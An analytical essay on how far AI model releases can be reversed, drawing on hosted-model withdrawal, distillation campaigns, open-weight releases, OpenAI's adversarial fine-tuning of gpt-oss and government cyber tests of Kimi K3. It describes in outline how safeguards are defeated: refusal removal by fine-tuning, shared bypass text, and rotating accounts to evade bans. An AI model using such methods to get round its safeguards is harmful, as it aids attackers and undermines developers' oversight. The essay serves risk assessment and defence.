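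The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

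The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but not that withdrawal would contain a dangerous ability that testers had missed. Anthropic knew what the model could do, and said it had received no reports of a jailbreak that led to harm. If someone had obtained a serious exploit during the three days that Fable 5 was online, they would still have had it after the model was switched off.

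Anthropic's comparison with other models would also help a developer with an inability claim. Suppose an outsider shows that the hypothetical version that scored 72 can write a certain exploit. The developer can give the same prompts to the version that scored 60 and to its rivals' models. If those models can write the exploit too, the finding is little reason to think the stronger version has passed the danger mark of 80. But the comparison covers only the tasks in the outsider's report, and the next report may describe something that no other model can do.

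### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that controls its servers can still lose control of its model's capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's outputs. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic made the attributions itself, using network addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

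| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways round censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of variations on one prompt. Bans had limited effect because the services that resold access replaced banned accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers.

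Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but banning the accounts could stop only further collection, because MiniMax already had the earlier answers. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that withdraws a model after three days may therefore be too late to keep others from collecting a lot of training material from it.

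Anthropic is especially concerned that distilled models will lack its safeguards. That matters less for an inability claim, which never depended on safeguards. The greater problem is that the copy's owner can keep improving it where the original developer can't monitor or withdraw it. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original because it learns only from the answers someone collected. But if users eventually get the version that scored 72 to 84, a copy with most of its skill might also pass 80, and it would keep running after the developer switched off the original.

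### Open weights

Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The UK's AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can keep their data private, adapt these models to their own work and rely on them without fear that the provider will change or retire them. But after releasing a model this way, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw it. AISI says these options are "lost permanently" on release.

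The developer also cannot fix the copies people already have. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, which examined the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, warns that once someone shares text that bypasses those safeguards, others can use it indefinitely.

An inability claim needs a larger margin if the model's weights are open. In the earlier formula *A* = *D* + *g* × *t*, *t* is the time for which the developer relies on its original test. Monitoring a hosted model can cut *t* to a few weeks. For an open-weight model, *t* is the whole period in which anyone might misuse the model, whatever the developer learns in the meantime.

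With the earlier figures, a gap *D* of 4 points at release and gains of 1 point a month, the version that scored 72 would reach the danger mark after four months and the version that scored 60 after sixteen. Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model for the harmful task, which increases *D*. If retraining added 5 points, the stronger version would already be past the mark at release, and the weaker one would reach it after eleven months. The margin therefore has to cover all future elicitation, at least until better defences raise the danger mark or the model no longer adds anything to what attackers have.

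### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can't solve this problem by monitoring, but it can measure more of the gap before release by retraining the model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for which it was making an inability claim. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

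Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so they used another model to insert errors into real instructions and trained the original model to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a system.

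They compared the result with three open-weight Chinese models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below "High":

| Tests | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point above o3 on practical know-how, below it on the others |
| Four outside biology tests | Similar to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Below human experts |
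| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Simulated networks | No successes without hints, for this model or o3 |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, where the original model hadn't refused. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably attract attention on a live system.

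OpenAI's safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after this training, and the company released it. The study is good evidence about what one expensive method could achieve in August 2025, but weaker about later methods. Many of the model's hacking failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too soon. Better scaffolding might correct these faults without teaching the model anything new about hacking. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge using simple scaffolding and a small training dataset.

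METR reviewed the method before release under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders could therefore see a careful estimate of the strongest test result, but they couldn't calculate the margin between it and the danger threshold.

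METR also pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so scoring below o3 does not imply a wide margin. METR's review was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days. The study did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the result for others to build on. An inability claim for an open-weight model has to cover such a company too, because the developer can't stop it.

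### Kimi K3

In July 2026, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, just before its parameters became public. Moonshot AI had launched it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to release the parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It covered only hacking, with a limited set of tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

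Kimi K3 was tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and it never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code they like. The strongest hosted models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

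Kimi K3's average performance may therefore understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. However, ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the chance per attempt, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The assessment describes no retraining of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss, and its tests capped each attempt at 100 million tokens. The results are useful evidence of what Kimi K3 could do in late July, but they don't set an upper limit on what users could later get from it. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the parameters, so neither the company nor the two governments can now recall the model if someone finds a better method of drawing out its capabilities.

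### What users keep

Banning a user's account stops him from getting more help from the model, but he keeps any working exploit he has already obtained and no longer needs the model to use it. The exploit works until someone repairs the flaw, and he can sell it or pass it on.

For software, defenders can still reduce the harm. Suppose an exploit works on 10,000 servers, and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers each month after the software's maker publishes a fix. After three months, 1,250 are still open to attack, whether or not the model is still available. The model's developer can help by telling the software's maker about the flaw sooner, but to do so it needs records of what the user asked and what the model answered. Deleting those records therefore makes a release harder to undo as well as harder to monitor.

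Defenders can also find the flaw first. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes one flaw that Google has repaired, along with serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and an operating system kernel. OpenAI did not name the last three products while it worked with others on repairs. In July, according to Moussouris, the White House launched a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and decide which to repair first.

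Withdrawing a model from everyone can slow defenders' efforts to find and fix flaws. Moussouris argues that flaws remain even when a model's safeguards make them harder to find. The June order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it for this work, and some waited two weeks to get it back. A developer that withdraws a model in an emergency could keep access open for vetted defenders, provided they are not the source of the problem.

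Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, so a laboratory technique that a novice has learned will still work years later. Governments can prepare vaccines, watch for outbreaks and make dangerous materials harder to buy, but these measures take much longer than a software update and can't help the first victims. Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in these kinds of defences because they expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach "High".

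People also still know how to get more capability from a model after it is withdrawn. A method they learned on the hypothetical developer's stronger version may also work on its fallback, the version that scored 60. If the method added 22 points, the fallback would be dangerous too, so the developer should test any new method on the fallback before relying on that version.

### When equal models are already available

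A developer may reply that whether a release can be undone matters little if people can already get an equally capable model elsewhere. On this view, a release should be judged by the harm it adds, and withdrawing one of several equally capable models prevents little harm. Anthropic and the security experts who signed the open letter made this argument about Fable 5. OpenAI made it about gpt-oss, since on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

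The existence of equally dangerous rival models can be a good reason to release a model, but it doesn't support the claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A developer that uses this argument is claiming that its model makes little difference, so it needs evidence about the alternatives as well as about its own model.

The alternatives must also be equally hard to control. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. But OpenAI could monitor o3 and withdraw it, which it can't do with gpt-oss. An open-weight model that is slightly weaker than a hosted one may therefore still add risk. The researchers avoided this problem when they compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but they probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added because they didn't retrain the other models.

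Often an equal model isn't available yet but is expected soon. AISI found that the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of hosted models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models across five fields. According to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), CAISI found that the gap was widening. Both findings can be true, because AISI measured only hacking.

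AISI sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If an equally capable open-weight model would appear in six months anyway, a developer that releases one now gives attackers six extra months with it. Defenders lose six months when they could have used the strongest hosted models to repair their systems.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a steady rise in danger. Suppose companies release open-weight models that score 70, 73, 76, 79 and 82 on the hypothetical scale. Each adds only 3 points to what people already have, but the final model is past the danger mark, and nobody can recall any of them. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider total risk as well as added risk. That requires a fixed danger threshold, which OpenAI has not published for biology.
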